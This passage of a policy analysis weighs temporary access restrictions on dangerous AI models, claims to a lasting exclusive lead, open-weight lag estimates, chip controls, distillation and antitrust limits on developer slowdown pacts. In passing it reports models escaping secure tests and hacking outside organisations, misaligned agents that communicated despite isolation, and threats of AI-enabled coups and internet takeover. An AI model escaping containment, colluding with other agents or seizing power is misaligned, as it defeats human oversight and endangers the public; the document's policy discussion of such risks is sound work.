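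A developer can restrict access both for safety and to protect its market position. Xataka notes that restricting access also protects a developer's competitive advantage, since OpenAI had recently stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI blamed the campaign partly on people linked to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A useful test is whether the developer would give a rival access for the same defensive work on the same terms. Glasswing partly meets this test because Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI, were members from the start.

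### Conditions for a fair restriction

A legislature that allows restricted access can keep the restrictions aimed at the hazard by attaching five conditions, whether a company or an agency decides who gets access.

**Published criteria.** The rule should state which capability justifies the restriction and what an applicant must show. A reasonable start would be the scale that Anthropic and its partners have drafted for rating ways around a model's safeguards. It scores a technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first criterion, and that would have been a strong reason not to withdraw Fable 5.

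A restriction could lapse after 90 days unless the regulator finds that the model still adds serious risk and that defenders are using the extra time. A restriction that can continue without new evidence starts to resemble indefinite exclusivity. The restriction should end early if safeguards make general release safe or if comparable models become widely available. Fable 5 shows that a developer can sell a safeguarded version of a model while restricting the other version, so extending the restriction need not delay the safeguarded one. The deadline also forces defenders to concentrate on the most important flaws.

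Any organisation with a defensive need and adequate security should be able to apply for access, including the developer's competitors. Anthropic took a step toward this on October 6 by opening three tiers of access to applications from qualifying security professionals. A small company that can't meet the security requirements could ask an approved firm to scan its software. If computing power is short, the criteria should favour software that many people depend on, and the government should have to justify any capacity it reserves for itself.

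The rule should reserve some access for independent researchers, whom neither the developer nor its partners choose. These researchers would need secure facilities and might have to delay publishing a dangerous finding until someone fixes the problem, but the developer should have no power to suppress the finding. Cryptographic hashes like Anthropic's could prove when they made it.

**A right of appeal.** In an emergency, the government may have to act before it can explain itself fully. The June 12 order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately, and a truly dangerous model might warrant that speed. But the government could still be required to give written reasons within two days, submit any secret evidence to a judge or an independent panel, and lift the order if the judge or panel did not uphold it within two weeks. When Anthropic called in June for a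 government blocking power, it specified a transparent process set out in law. Customers should have the same right of appeal, so that a hospital or a small security firm that fails to get access can find out why and try again.

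## Judging a claim to a lasting exclusive lead

A restriction on one dangerous model can end when its safeguards improve or comparable models become common. Some proposals would instead keep advanced AI with particular companies or countries indefinitely. A durable exclusive advantage is a lead in advanced models that law or policy protects with no end date and no condition tied to a hazard. Its supporters usually cite the same dangers that justify temporary restrictions, but those dangers justify only part of what they propose.

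### What supporters have to show

The argument for demanding a separate justification runs as follows.

1. Evidence that a model is dangerous justifies limits on that model while the danger lasts.
2. A durable exclusive advantage also shuts out developers whose models are safe, and it continues after the danger has passed. It therefore needs further support.
3. The hazard must persist for as long as the lead does.
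4. The holders must be safer than the developers or countries they exclude.
5. The holders must be able to keep the lead to themselves.
6. The resulting concentration of power must do less harm than it prevents.
7. No milder measure would reduce the harm as much.

Someone who establishes only the first premise has justified a hazard-specific rule. The British test in which GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network is a good reason to require safeguards on any model with that skill, whoever built it. It is not a reason to let only OpenAI build such models, or to preserve that privilege until 2036.

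The last five claims all have to be true. Someone who was 80 percent sure of each would be only about 33 percent sure of all five if the claims were independent. They aren't completely independent, since a lead that is soon lost also concentrates less power. A legislature might reasonably act on a 33 percent chance if the alternative was bad enough, but it should then choose a measure that it can reverse, and a lead with no end date is hard to reverse.

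### How drug law separates safety from exclusivity

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei compared advanced AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if badly designed. He used the comparison only to support testing and a government power to block unsafe models. American drug law also gives some companies exclusive rights, but through separate provisions, for separate reasons and for fixed terms.

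| Provision | What the company must show | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The drug is safe and effective for its intended use | Until the FDA withdraws it |
| Exclusivity for a new active ingredient | The FDA has never approved the ingredient before | 5 years |
| Exclusivity for a drug for a rare disease | The drug treats a disease that few Americans have | 7 years |
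| Exclusivity for a new biological medicine | The FDA has never licensed the medicine before | 12 years |
| Patent | The invention is new, useful and not obvious | 20 years from the application |

Approval doesn't give a company any right to keep competitors out. The exclusivity provisions exist because trials are expensive and copying a finished drug is cheap, so companies might not pay for the trials if rivals could copy the drug immediately. Congress added a stronger incentive for rare-disease drugs because they would have few buyers.

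The exclusive rights are also narrower than they may sound. During the five-year term, a generic manufacturer generally can't rely on the first company's trials, but a rival that runs its own trials can still apply. Rivals can also develop different drugs for the same disease. Even under the rare-disease provision, the strongest of these exclusivities, the FDA can approve a competitor's version early if it is clinically superior or if the first company can't make enough.

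An AI law that followed this pattern would put safety tests in one provision and any exclusivity in another, which would have its own stated purpose and an expiry date. Critics could then attack the exclusivity without weakening the tests, and a court or a later legislature could remove either provision and keep the other.

The comparison with drug exclusivity fails in several ways, most of which weaken the case for exclusivity in AI. American AI companies have already invested hundreds of billions of dollars without a guaranteed lead, so they seem to need less encouragement than drug companies do. Exclusivity terms for drugs are also far too long for AI. If rivals need about four months to catch up, a five-year term would be 15 times as long as the lead a developer could expect without it.

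When a drug's exclusivity ends, the original trials are still good evidence that a generic version is safe, because it contains the same active ingredient. A competitor's AI model is a different system and needs its own tests. A company with the only treatment for a disease can charge too much for it, but a company with an exclusive lead in AI might also be able to use its model to take over a government.

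### The case for a lasting lead

The simplest argument for a lead is that it allows more time for safety work. Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, made this argument in October for a bill to protect American models from foreign copying. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, he said that each month the United States keeps adversaries from stealing its progress is a month in which to build safeguards. A developer with no rival close behind can more easily delay a release when a test goes badly.

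A small group of holders is also easier to oversee. A regulator with 30 inspectors could station ten at each of three developers, but only one at each of thirty. With only three to oversee, it could also learn how each company works.

Amodei's argument is about countries. He expects AI to become the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with perhaps 100 million members. A government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, building drones and weapons research. He suggests that a nation three years behind could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make political repression permanent, so it would be especially important for democracies to be ahead.

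Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, defend one another and share the economic benefits. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. Other countries could join by meeting the coalition's standards, and he hopes the whole world eventually will.

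This is the best version of the case because it explains why the lead might need to last. A hostile government with superior weapons remains dangerous as long as it is hostile, whereas a software flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has fixed it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a precedent. It recognises only five states as nuclear powers, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. In return, the treaty promised the other members access to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the five to negotiate towards disarmament.

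Amodei writes that the most powerful AI systems may soon be more like weaponizable nuclear material than like airplanes, and that governments may then need more aggressive measures. He doesn't think AI has reached that stage, and for now he advises against acting before the evidence supports it.

### A country's lead and a company's lead

The coalition argument does not support a protected lead for any one company. It depends on the coalition staying ahead of its adversaries, and thirty competing developers could maintain that lead as well as three. Amodei says he worries that neither governments nor companies can safely be fully entrusted with AI. He cites the East India Company as a firm that acquired some of the powers of a state.

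A country excluded from Amodei's coalition could end its exclusion by changing its conduct, much as a newcomer can comply with a hazard-specific rule by being safe. The coalition's advantage is therefore not quite a lasting exclusive one. The AI OVERWATCH Act's permanent chip ban, which Amodei supports as a first step, has no provision for ending if a country changes its conduct.

Policies aimed at a foreign country can protect particular companies at home. In the summer of 2026, senior American officials considered sanctioning Chinese makers of open-weight models, putting them on a trade blacklist, and banning American cloud companies from doing business with them. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on national security grounds, while executives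 at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would lock in their market position. The administration shelved the idea and turned to making American models more competitive.

Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. That was probably true of both sides, since Nvidia sells chips to the people who run open models. The likely effect on the market is clearer than the motives. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that in September the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index, at 60 percent of the price. Blocking Chinese models would have removed much of the cheapest competition that American companies face, including models that posed no particular danger.

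### How far behind are open-weight models?

A lead is worth little if rivals catch up before anyone can use it. Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months deserves some checking, partly because Mozilla promotes open software.

Mozilla used data from the evaluator METR on the length of task that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It found that open models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. It estimates that the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead is 0.8 of a doubling, and closed models can handle tasks 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as long. When a closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open one can handle a task of about seven hours.

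Other estimates use different tests.

| Source | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 3 months; 6 for the best American model |
| AISI, on a model from June 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
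| Epoch AI's cyber index | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached almost the same figure as Mozilla with its own index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, instead counted the days since a closed model on public sale first matched the current open leader. On December 3, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

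Four months therefore seems about right for general ability, but too short for cyberattacks. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, matched a four-month-old closed model on narrow cyber tasks and a seven-month-old one on longer simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts a newer version six to seven months behind on cyber skills. A legislature should use the lag measured for the hazard it is worried about.

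All these figures compare open models with closed ones that the researchers could test. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company used its best model internally for three months before selling it, and an open model trailed the public version by four months, the company's real lead would be about seven months.

The lag also matters more for some hazards than for others. Closed developers have stayed ahead since at least 2024, so a relative lead can last for years. But a particular dangerous skill becomes public within months, even if the leader has moved further ahead by then. A relative lead may help a country worried about a rival army. It does much less against a criminal, who needs only a model good enough to hack into a hospital.

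### Three ways to protect a lead

Export controls on chips are the most developed method. Amodei calls them a major contributor to America's overall lead. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call them a modest intervention of a kind countries often use to stay ahead in technology. They think the controls are far less effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available. Both views can be right, because a chip shortage could keep Chinese developers a few months behind without stopping them from publishing what they build.

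Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the chip controls, and enforcement is imperfect. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot in July of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Within the United States, the controls affect competition between developers less than a licence would, because an American start-up can still buy the same chips as OpenAI. If Congress had to renew the controls every two or three years, it could review each time how much they had slowed Chinese developers.

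Limits on open-weight models can restrict who publishes them or who uses them. A ban on publication by American companies would achieve very little while foreign companies keep publishing. Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Banning Ergo would leave the more capable Kimi available to every attacker, and American customers who wanted an open model would have to use a Chinese one.

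A ban on use can't prevent that kind of misuse either, because attackers would ignore it. It could reduce a different hazard, such as hidden flaws in a model that runs part of a power station. In November, two Republican committee chairmen in the House urged the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the American companies the chairmen investigated included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which had all adopted Chinese models. A ban limited to sensitive systems would leave most of the market open, but it would still exclude a Chinese model that passed every security test. Lawmakers should therefore explain why testing isn't enough.

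Congress has also considered a milder approach, a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). If the bill worked, customers would have a safer choice and could still use the Chinese models.

The remaining method is to prevent distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a rival's more advanced model and trains its own on the answers. Distillation is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently, and it is hard to prevent completely. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026),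 Anthropic responded to copying attempts in October by stopping users from editing earlier parts of a conversation and by isolating its models from one another.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Whitesides co-sponsors, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with companies to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for preventing them. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that one of the sponsors gave a commercial reason, saying that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. Whitesides wanted time for safeguards. Both reasons are respectable, but they call for different laws. Protecting an investment might justify barring rivals from copying a model for a fixed term, as with drugs, while a law meant to protect the public would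 require the developer to use the extra time to make its model safer.

A broad ban on training with other companies' outputs could also hurt American newcomers. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Chinese and other models to generate early training data for its own. A law could avoid this by prohibiting fraud and evasion of a developer's security measures while leaving permitted uses alone.

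### The case against a lasting lead

The most serious objection is that the holders could use their lead to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to overthrow a government normally needs help from many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. If AI can do their work, a small group could seize power without them. The paper identifies three ways this could happen: leaders could replace staff with AI that obeys only them, developers could build secret loyalties into systems that other people rely on, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

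A lasting exclusive advantage would create the third condition by law. If several independent institutions have comparable AI, one of them may notice a plot or resist it. If only one company or agency has it, the others have to rely on its restraint. Amodei worries about the same danger, such as an automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders. His remedies include a legal review panel or court with access to an "off switch". He also proposes that anyone facing government legal action should have AI at least as capable as the AI the government is using against them. A government could not honour that right if it kept the best AI to itself.

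Critics of this objection could reply that competition also puts dangerous AI in more hands, and that a terrorist is more likely to misuse it than an elected government is. This is a good reason to keep some capabilities away from the public, but it doesn't justify giving them to a single holder, because a country could restrict a model to five approved institutions that watch one another.

Relying on very few models also means many organisations can fail together. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June to comply with the government's order, its business customers lost the service without warning. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, contrasts this with an open model on a company's own machines, which nobody else can turn off, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). If each supplier has a 1 percent chance of failing completely in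 a given year, and every hospital uses the same one, there is a 1 percent chance that they all lose service. If hospitals can switch between two unrelated suppliers, the chance that both fail is 0.01 percent. The benefit would be smaller if one supplier had trained its model on the other's outputs, because the two could share flaws.

There is also no good evidence yet that the current leaders are safer than the developers a lasting lead would exclude. The Straits Times reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of models escaping secure tests and hacking outside organisations. Leicht cautions against reading too much into such incidents, which appear first at the leading labs because only those labs have models powerful enough to cause them. He expects careless developers to do worse once they have similar models. He may well be right about some of them, but this is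 a prediction, and regulators can judge each developer on its conduct when it has such a model.

Finally, the leader may use its lead to go faster. If a company is four months ahead and uses one of those months to test each model properly, its lead makes the public safer. If it instead releases every model as soon as it can, to win customers or reassure investors, the public gets the concentration of power without the extra caution. The race models examined earlier show how strong that temptation can be, and it remains whatever one assumes about the danger of AI. Any legal protection for a lead should therefore at least require the holder to show how it has used the time.

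Keeping a lead can also conflict with using it for safety work. Governments failed to control encryption software in the 1990s, but Leicht thinks a government could make control of AI stable because AI depends on chips, huge data centres and vulnerable investments. A government could also use the best AI to watch for developers that were catching up and to widen the gap. But widening the gap means building more capable models quickly, which leaves the country less time for safety work.

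### Dividing control under security rules

Leicht expects governments to tighten their control of AI whatever anyone argues, because the risks are real and governments are powerful. He would accept the security measures but divide the power they create between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside organisations.

An intelligence agency could report which groups were trying to steal a model, while a civilian agency set the security standard and decided which companies met it. Congress could authorise the controls for two years at a time, and independent evaluators could test both the models and the government's use of them. Then no agency could exclude a developer on secret evidence that nobody else had examined.

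Dividing legal powers among Congress, the civilian agency and the evaluators would answer part of the objection about seizing power, without giving everyone advanced models. But these institutions would not have independent judgement if they all learned about a model only from its developer. Each would need its own technical staff and direct access to the model. Giving more people access would also create more opportunities for theft, so the government would have to pay for better security at every institution involved.

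### Resilience as a milder measure

If dangerous capabilities will spread within months anyway, governments could focus on making society harder to damage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observed that many approaches to AI risk focus on changing models and controlling access to them. It proposed that governments and companies also build society's ability to adapt.

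In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan describe what this would involve. Experts would use AI to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and governments would pay people who report flaws. Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders for dangerous sequences, and authorities would track access to dangerous materials. These defences would also work against an attacker who used a stolen model, a foreign one or no AI at all.

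Software testing offers some support for this approach. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find certain flaws far faster than people can. Attackers could use them, but so could the companies that wrote the software, and those companies had better access to their own code. The tools became a standard part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the earlier spread of the internet went much less smoothly, and that teenagers could bring down major shopping sites before defences improved.

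They also argue that attempts to keep AI exclusive will have to escalate. If chip controls don't stop capabilities from spreading, a government would need to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. A breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat all of these measures at once, leaving a country that had relied on them poorly prepared. This argument is persuasive for capabilities that many developers are about to reach, but less so for one that still needs tens of thousands of chips, which a government can count and inspect.

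Resilience has its own difficulties. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it needs money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, which the federal government has not been good at. The backlog of unfixed flaws from Project Glasswing shows that finding a weakness is much easier than repairing it. Resilience places no direct costs on AI companies, but a rural hospital would have to find staff to install every repair unless the government helped.

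How well resilience works as a substitute depends on the hazard. Against cyberattacks, repairs with temporary restrictions on the most dangerous models are milder than a lasting lead and probably more useful, since the relevant skills spread within months. Against biological attacks, DNA screening would supplement safeguards on the models but not replace them. Neither hazard is a reason to protect a particular company's lead.

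The claim to a lasting lead is most plausible for military AI, where it concerns a country's lead over a rival state. Civilian advances such as better hospital software don't protect a country from a drone attack. Even here, chip controls that a legislature must regularly renew would preserve most of the benefit of a permanent ban. They would also leave the government something to offer China in return for limits that both countries could verify.

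## Judging agreements between developers to slow down

The leading developers could also agree among themselves to slow down, without waiting for a law or a treaty. Such an agreement might reduce a real danger, but it could also protect its members from competition. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed such cooperation in September 2026, subscribers sued the leading companies within a week.

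### The plan to pace the frontier

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He had concluded that AI was now speeding up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face attack had done little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Now he believed that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

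His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order.

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They check its training methods as well as its finished models, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
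3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Coordination between companies raises many more antitrust problems than hiring evaluators, which a company can do without consulting its competitors. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, such coordination could extend to limits on training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei wrote that the government would not have to join the companies' discussions, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. He considered regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective way to slow down. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to set voluntary standards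 in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed "variations" of the plan within hours. Their support was less specific than the headlines suggested. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right."

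President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, also objected, comparing the plan to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, particularly when Anthropic was winning the race.

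### Would it be a cartel?

David Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling them to stop pretending that antitrust law "has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He also thought they had commercial reasons to be careful, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to lawsuits.

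A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition among themselves, usually to raise their profits. An agreement to slow down could raise developers' profits in the same way, even if they all sincerely wanted more safety. Suppose two developers each spend $15 billion a year building better models. If one halves its spending, it saves $7.5 billion but loses $10 billion in sales to its rival. If both halve their spending, each saves $7.5 billion and neither loses customers to the other. The agreement removes the financial penalty for slowing down, but it also raises both companies' profits while their customers wait longer for better models.

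Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which he presented as a benefit. An antitrust lawyer would read the same phrase as a warning that the agreement might restrict competition.

Sacks is right that no law stops a company from slowing down alone, but it may achieve much less than if its competitors slowed down too. In Gan's race model, restraint by one lab out of three brought only about a quarter of the benefit of the same restraint by all three. Sacks also undercut his own argument by writing that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two companies "to agree not to build it", since such an agreement is what would get them into legal trouble.

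### What American law forbids

The main legal obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers restraints of trade and which Singh invoked against Project Glasswing. Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints.

Courts treat some agreements as automatically illegal, or illegal "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers, rig bids, or cut output for no purpose except to limit competition. If two bakeries agree on the price of bread, a court won't ask whether the price was fair. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. An agreement between two bakeries to share a delivery van would probably pass.

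Holland & Knight expect this classification to decide the outcome for a pacing agreement, because a good safety reason is unlikely to save an agreement that a court regards as a bare restriction on output. Developers could reply that they would be limiting only how fast AI improves, not how much of it anyone can buy, and that courts usually treat an agreement as automatically illegal only if it is of a type they know well. That argument seems respectable, but a court might accept it and still find the agreement illegal.

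The difficulty is a 1978 Supreme Court decision, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society defended the ban by arguing that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work and leave the public with dangerous buildings.

The Court did not deny that this could happen. It held that a judge applying the rule of reason may consider only an agreement's effect on competition, and that the law "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". Congress had decided in favour of competition, and anyone who wanted an exception had to ask Congress for it. The Court added that a general exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

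This is very close to the argument for pacing, which is also that competition makes skilled people careless. Developers could point out that the engineers' ban covered every project, however simple, whereas a safety standard can be limited to dangerous capabilities. The Court also accepted that some professional rules may promote competition. A shared safety test might do so by letting customers compare products. An agreement to improve all products more slowly is much harder to defend on that ground.

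Judges have reason to be wary of competitors who decide together how fast a technology should advance. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay equipment that would reduce smog. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. Amodei wants delay in order to protect the public, whereas the carmakers' delay harmed it, but both groups of companies could describe their cooperation as responsible research.

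### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription since September 12.

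Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They also cite Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and note that its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

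The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order. According to Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026), the order would ban joint limits on development speed, computing power and release dates, but would leave each company free to slow down on its own.

SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and take its dispute to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). The judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other companies (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, November 16, 2026), but did not decide in that ruling whether anyone broke the law.

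The claim looks weak on the public evidence. Companies that respond similarly to the same danger may not have agreed to anything, and Musk did not commit to anything by saying "Dario is right." The talks that Lehane confirmed are more serious, but they may have been about testing methods rather than speed. The plaintiffs also have to show that the alleged agreement made their subscriptions worse, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only two months later.

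Even a weak case can discourage useful cooperation. Suppose 30 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a jury decides that a slowdown made the service 5 percent less valuable. The damages would be $30 million a month, or $90 million after tripling, more than $1 billion a year. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to avoid even harmless safety meetings.

### What existing law protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Congress passed it in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. The act requires courts to weigh the effects of a joint research project instead of treating it as automatically illegal. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of their agreement, a winning plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of triple damages. In the example above,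 the companies would owe $30 million a month instead of $90 million.

The Act would suit developers that wanted to work together on a better test for biological misuse. It gives very little protection to an agreement to slow down, because it does not cover agreements that restrict the members' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect the project's secrets. A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to organisations that write technical standards, but not to the companies that take part in them.

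In 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department published guidelines on how they judged collaboration between competitors, but withdrew them in December 2024 without issuing a replacement. Under the old guidelines, the agencies would not normally challenge joint research if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work. An agreement among nearly all the leading American developers would probably have failed that test, so the withdrawal did not take away any permission to slow down together. It mostly left companies without guidance on smaller questions, such as how much technical detail rivals may exchange and what precautions they should take when they do.

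### Four kinds of agreement

The possible agreements differ greatly in how much competition they remove, though much of the debate treats "coordination" as a single thing. The table lists them from least to most risky.

| Agreement | What it could do for safety | How it could harm competition | Likely treatment in US courts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing incident data | Helps others avoid the same failure | Reveals rivals' plans or unreleased products | Weighing of effects; low risk if the data are limited |
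| Common test methods | Makes results comparable | Favours the models of whoever designs the tests | Weighing of effects; low risk if anyone can take part |
| Common safety thresholds | Stops careless developers from undercutting careful ones | Excludes newcomers, or discourages anyone from doing better | Probably weighing of effects; serious risk if members enforce them jointly |
| Joint limit on capability growth | Gives more time to deal with every hazard | Delays better products and can fix the companies' ranking | Possibly automatic illegality |

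Agreements to share information about incidents are the easiest to defend. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's rivals needed to know how isolated agents had managed to communicate so that they could check their own systems, but not when OpenAI would release its next model or what it would charge. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Developers could apply this to AI incidents by sending reports to an independent body, which would remove commercial details before passing the reports on.

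The signatories to the White House accord will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, which leaves the companies a lot to settle among themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". If only the six signatories were admitted to the meetings, they could choose tests that suited closed models and were difficult for an open-weight start-up to run.

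The president's signature probably does not protect those meetings from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity.

A common safety threshold goes further, because it affects what members may build or sell. In Holland & Knight's example, a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain rate must pass agreed checks before its developer continues. This resembles a hazard-specific rule, except that competitors wrote it. Such an agreement should set only a minimum, leaving each member free to do more. It would become much more dangerous if members jointly punished outsiders, for instance by refusing to sell cloud computing to a start-up that had not signed.

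A joint limit on capability growth restricts both safe and dangerous improvements, so it would slow a model's progress in medicine as much as its progress in hacking. It is position-shaping because it changes the terms on which developers compete. How much it helps the leader depends on its form. Suppose the leading model scores 150 on a capability index and its nearest rival scores 140. If each company's model may gain at most two points a month, the rival can never catch up while the leader uses its full allowance. If no model may go above 150 until an agreed date, the rival can draw level. A shared ceiling therefore leaves much more room for competition than a shared limit on the rate of improvement, though both delay better models for customers.

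### The position in Europe

American developers sell their models in Europe, so an agreement lawful in the United States could still break EU law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but unlike the Sherman Act, it contains a written exception. To qualify for it, the companies must show that their agreement improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, and that consumers get a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must also be indispensable, and the agreement must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

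The European Commission applied this exception in 1999, when it approved a plan by nearly all of Europe's washing-machine manufacturers to stop selling their least energy-efficient models. Some buyers would pay more for a machine, but the Commission estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost. Similar reasoning could support a threshold that kept the most dangerous AI models off the market, and the subscribers who waited for a safer model would be among the people it protected.

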